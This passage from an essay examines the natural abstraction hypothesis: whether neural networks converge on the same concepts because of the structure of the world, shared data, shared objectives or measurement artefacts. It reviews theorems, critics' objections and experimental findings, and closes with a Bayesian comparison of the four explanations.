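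Researchers could test for redundancy by cutting each photograph in half and checking whether each half alone is enough to predict a variable found in the network. They could test for mediation by checking whether one half still helps to predict the other once the variable is known. "Dog" might pass the first test, at least when both halves show part of the animal, but it would probably fail the second, because the halves also share fur colour and lighting. If it passed only the first, the theorem would still imply that any latent that explains everything the two halves have in common must determine whether there is a dog.

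However, the theorem doesn't imply that a learner has the concept in a form it can use. For example, Bob may use $X_1$ as his latent, which here means storing the left half of the photograph pixel by pixel. These pixels determine whether there is a dog, but Bob may have no practical way of working that out.

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, had noticed a related gap in Wentworth's earlier work, which did not discuss how learners encode abstractions. They also objected that his theorems applied only in infinite limits and that there had been no major experimental tests. Wentworth accepted the points about encoding and infinite limits, and replied that he ran experiments mainly to find the right theory rather than to provide defensible proof. The 2025 error bounds partly address the objection about infinite limits, but the encoding problem remains.

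Chan, Lang and Jenner distinguish the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that a particular mathematical account, based on redundant information, describes these abstractions. Similar kernels could support the first claim without supporting the second.

A more philosophical objection is that a match between networks doesn't show what their representations are about. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) base this objection on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could mean "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or it could mean "dog or horse in poor light" and always be right. Correlations between the state and the world fit both readings. Finding the same state in a second network doesn't settle which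 reading is correct, because the state is ambiguous there too.

Landau and Keren suggest that what a state represents could be determined by its function, meaning what the rest of the system uses it for. Some philosophers hold that only evolution can give a state such a function, which would exclude neural networks. Nicholas Shea's theory, which Landau and Keren favour, allows functions to come from learning as well. Landau and Keren don't dispute the modest claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, but they object to drawing conclusions about the structure of reality from that similarity.

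The objection is sound against kernel comparisons, but it has less force against experiments that intervene on a network. When Murphy and Brostow moved a language model's direction for an object into an image classifier, the classifier's score for the correct class rose. This is evidence about what the direction does, but it does not show whether the direction represents "dog" or "dog or horse in poor light". Landau and Keren are less convincing when they cite the chance correction of Gröger and colleagues as a practical case of Fodor's problem. That correction shuffles the inputs to remove accidental similarity between two models, so it would not remove the effect of a horse that reliably triggers the dog state.

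### Does the world fix the variables?

The best argument for claim 3 is that mediation and redundancy depend only on the joint distribution of the observations. If two agents agree on this distribution, they must also agree on which functions of the observations are natural latents. But the argument assumes that they also divide the system into the same parts.

Whether a variable is a natural latent depends on how the data is divided. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a single roll of a loaded die is not enough to determine its bias, but a batch of 500 rolls is, so the bias is an approximate natural latent of two such batches.

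Dividing the same information differently can also make a natural latent disappear. Suppose two patches of gas are described by $(T, a)$ and $(T, b)$, where $T$ is the temperature and $a$ and $b$ are the remaining details, scaled so that they don't depend on $T$ or on each other. $T$ is then a natural latent of the two patches. If the same information is instead divided into $T$ and $(a, b)$, the temperature can't be recovered from the second part, so $T$ is not a natural latent of these parts.

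Chan, Lang and Jenner had also raised this dependence on the choice of variables. Wentworth replied that the universe has a preferred division, because causes act locally. He argued that no creature senses a blend of five distant patches of space, and that how one describes the inside of each patch makes no difference. One of the critics answered that physicists often describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which mixes information from all of them. Locality rules out my second way of dividing the gas, since no region of space contains only the temperature, but it is less clear that locality determines a single division in every case.

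A similar dispute followed *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter objected that whether things form a cluster depends on the space used to measure their similarity. For example, colours that are close together in one standard coordinate system can be far apart in another. A defender replied that information theory doesn't need clusters, and gave the example of points drawn from two groups and then smoothly warped until no clusters were visible. The shortest description of the points still mentions two groups. This is a good defence of natural latents, which stay the same under any one-to-one relabelling of a part's values, but it doesn't help the network experiments, because nearly all of their scores depend on distances.

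Critics have questioned even the standard example of a natural abstraction, a gas. Its entropy depends on how many microscopic states look the same at the large scale. In classical physics these states form a continuum, so one has to divide them into cells before counting, and the physics doesn't determine how. Changing the size of equal cells only adds a constant to the entropy, but the choice of large-scale quantities that define "looking the same" matters more.

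The definition of a natural latent requires only that separate patches give the same value, so a natural latent doesn't need a single microscopic basis. This answers another complaint, that temperature has no such basis because a gas of molecules and a gas of photons have little in common.

The critics' more serious point is that physics uses different theories at different scales, and these theories don't always merge smoothly. Ray optics predicts infinite brightness where light rays focus, while wave optics predicts a pattern of fringes. Learners that observe the world at very different scales may therefore settle on different summaries. Each summary could still reflect something real, but it would depend on the learner's scale and instruments as well as on the world.

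Most networks also learn from what people wrote or photographed, so the natural latents available to them are those of these records. In the horoscope example from the previous section, the star sign is a natural latent of the text if one can tell it from either half of a horoscope and the two halves have nothing else in common. Two language models could then be bound to agree on the star sign, even though it is a human convention.

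### Convergent evolution as a model for concepts

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a less ambitious account of agreement. Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because they all needed to swim fast. But this shape also depends on having a backbone, so squid, which hunt in the same water, look nothing like sharks. Likewise, the post argues, learners develop similar abstractions when they face similar pressures in similar environments, and a change of architecture or training can end the agreement.

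The post still predicts that some concepts will be very widely shared. Computation takes resources, so every physical learner has reason to compress what it observes. Treating an apple as one object replaces about $10^{25}$ numbers with a few, such as its position and momentum. The post therefore predicts that aliens would discover arithmetic and the concept of a physical object. They would also have concepts of containers and tools if they lived at a similar scale to ours, and of chairs and money if they studied Earth. On this view, natural latents are one source of convergence, but they don't determine which abstractions a given learner will use.

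The post's main example is image classifiers that agree with people on ordinary photographs. A barely visible change to a picture of an apple can make such a classifier confident that the picture shows a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on each picture at several resolutions at once and required consistent answers. The changes needed to fool these classifiers then made sense to people. When a picture of a cloud was altered to be classified as a mountain, for instance, it gained a dark outline, and the white of the cloud became snow. The post concludes that human-like visual concepts depend on a constraint like this as well as on the photographs.

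The results fit that conclusion, but they also fit one more favourable to natural abstractions. Real objects stay the same when viewed from further away, so the constraint may have taught the classifiers a fact about the world that ordinary training had left out.

One commenter who works with natural abstractions asked how the two hypotheses differ. The commenter argued that the pressures that matter are predicting well and using time and memory efficiently, and that nearly every learner faces both. The commenter conceded that if agreement required more shared pressures than these, the natural abstraction hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting. Much of the dispute is therefore an empirical question about how much two learners must have in common to agree.

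Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to think that general pressures are enough to lead learners to natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts, so a learner with limited capacity should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, so a learner that has to cope with missing or faulty inputs should tend to track it. They offer these as intuitive expectations, not as theorems. The theory does not yet show that a network can find such variables with a realistic amount of data and computation.

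It is also unclear what would count against the hypothesis. Suppose two learners are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, and only the first learns the concept "blue". Few defenders would give up the hypothesis over that. One defender has replied that an environment offers a discrete set of natural abstractions, and that limited learners use different subsets. Finding learners whose abstractions varied continuously would be evidence against the hypothesis.

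By this standard, the networks that learned to combine group operations mildly support the hypothesis, since the matrix representations they used all came from a fixed list. Sparse autoencoders count against it, because they divide the same region of a network's activations differently from run to run, but that may be a fault of the autoencoders rather than a property of the network.

The post's author cares about this distinction because of moral concepts. Some people think that Claude Opus 3, a language model made by Anthropic, learned a fairly general concept of goodness. If that concept is natural, it should stay close to the human one even when a powerful system relies on it heavily. If only similarly trained models converge on it, strong optimisation could find cases where it differs from the human concept, as happened with the apple and the toaster. The commenter who defended natural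 abstractions doubts that "good" is one of them.

### Four explanations for the same findings

Agreement between networks can come from the structure of the world, shared data (including different records of the same human subjects), a shared objective or architecture, or the way researchers measure agreement. The table shows which findings we would expect from each explanation alone. The entries are judgements, and some are debatable.

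| Finding | Structure of the world | Shared data | Shared objective or architecture | Artefact of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider copies of an image classifier have a higher CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Late layers agree after training on true labels but not on shuffled ones | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| First layers agree before any training | No | No | Yes | No |
| Better language models share more neighbours with vision models among 1,024 pictures | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
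| That overlap nearly vanishes among 15 million pictures | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Models trained on separate texts in different languages agree | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Directions from language models work in image classifiers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Changing only the contrastive objective changes which inputs are neighbours | No | No | Yes | No |
| Models of molecules and materials agree more as they become more accurate | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

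Shared training data predicts every finding in the table that the structure of the world predicts. Even the models of matter often learn from simulations that use the same approximations.

Gyges thinks it unlikely that networks agree because they are all similar systems or because people have passed on their own biases, since image models trained without labels still align with text models, and models trained only on text can compress images and speech. But people still chose the photographs and the topics of the texts. The compression result may show only that language models are good at finding patterns in any sequence, whether or not they have a concept of what a picture shows. Gyges also argues that we can safely reject the hypothesis that models are uncorrelated. This is correct, but it is evidence against only the last column of the table.

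A small calculation shows how little a finding that all four explanations predict should change one's view. Suppose exactly one of the four is the main cause of agreement, and each starts with a probability of 25 per cent. Let the chance of seeing wider networks agree more be 0.9 under each of the first three explanations and 0.8 under the last. After the finding, the probability that the structure of the world is the main cause is

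$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.9}{0.25 \times (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8)} = \frac{0.9}{3.5} \approx 0.257.$$

The probability has risen by less than one percentage point. Ten independent findings of this kind would raise it to about 30 per cent, but no number of them could raise it above a third, because they don't distinguish between the first three explanations.

A finding could have a 0.6 chance of appearing if the structure of the world is the main cause of convergence, and a 0.1 chance under each of the other explanations. One such finding would raise the probability that the world's structure is the main cause from 25 per cent to $0.6/0.9$, or about 67 per cent. Close agreement on fine distinctions might qualify if it held between learners with different objectives and architectures, trained on data that people had neither selected nor described.
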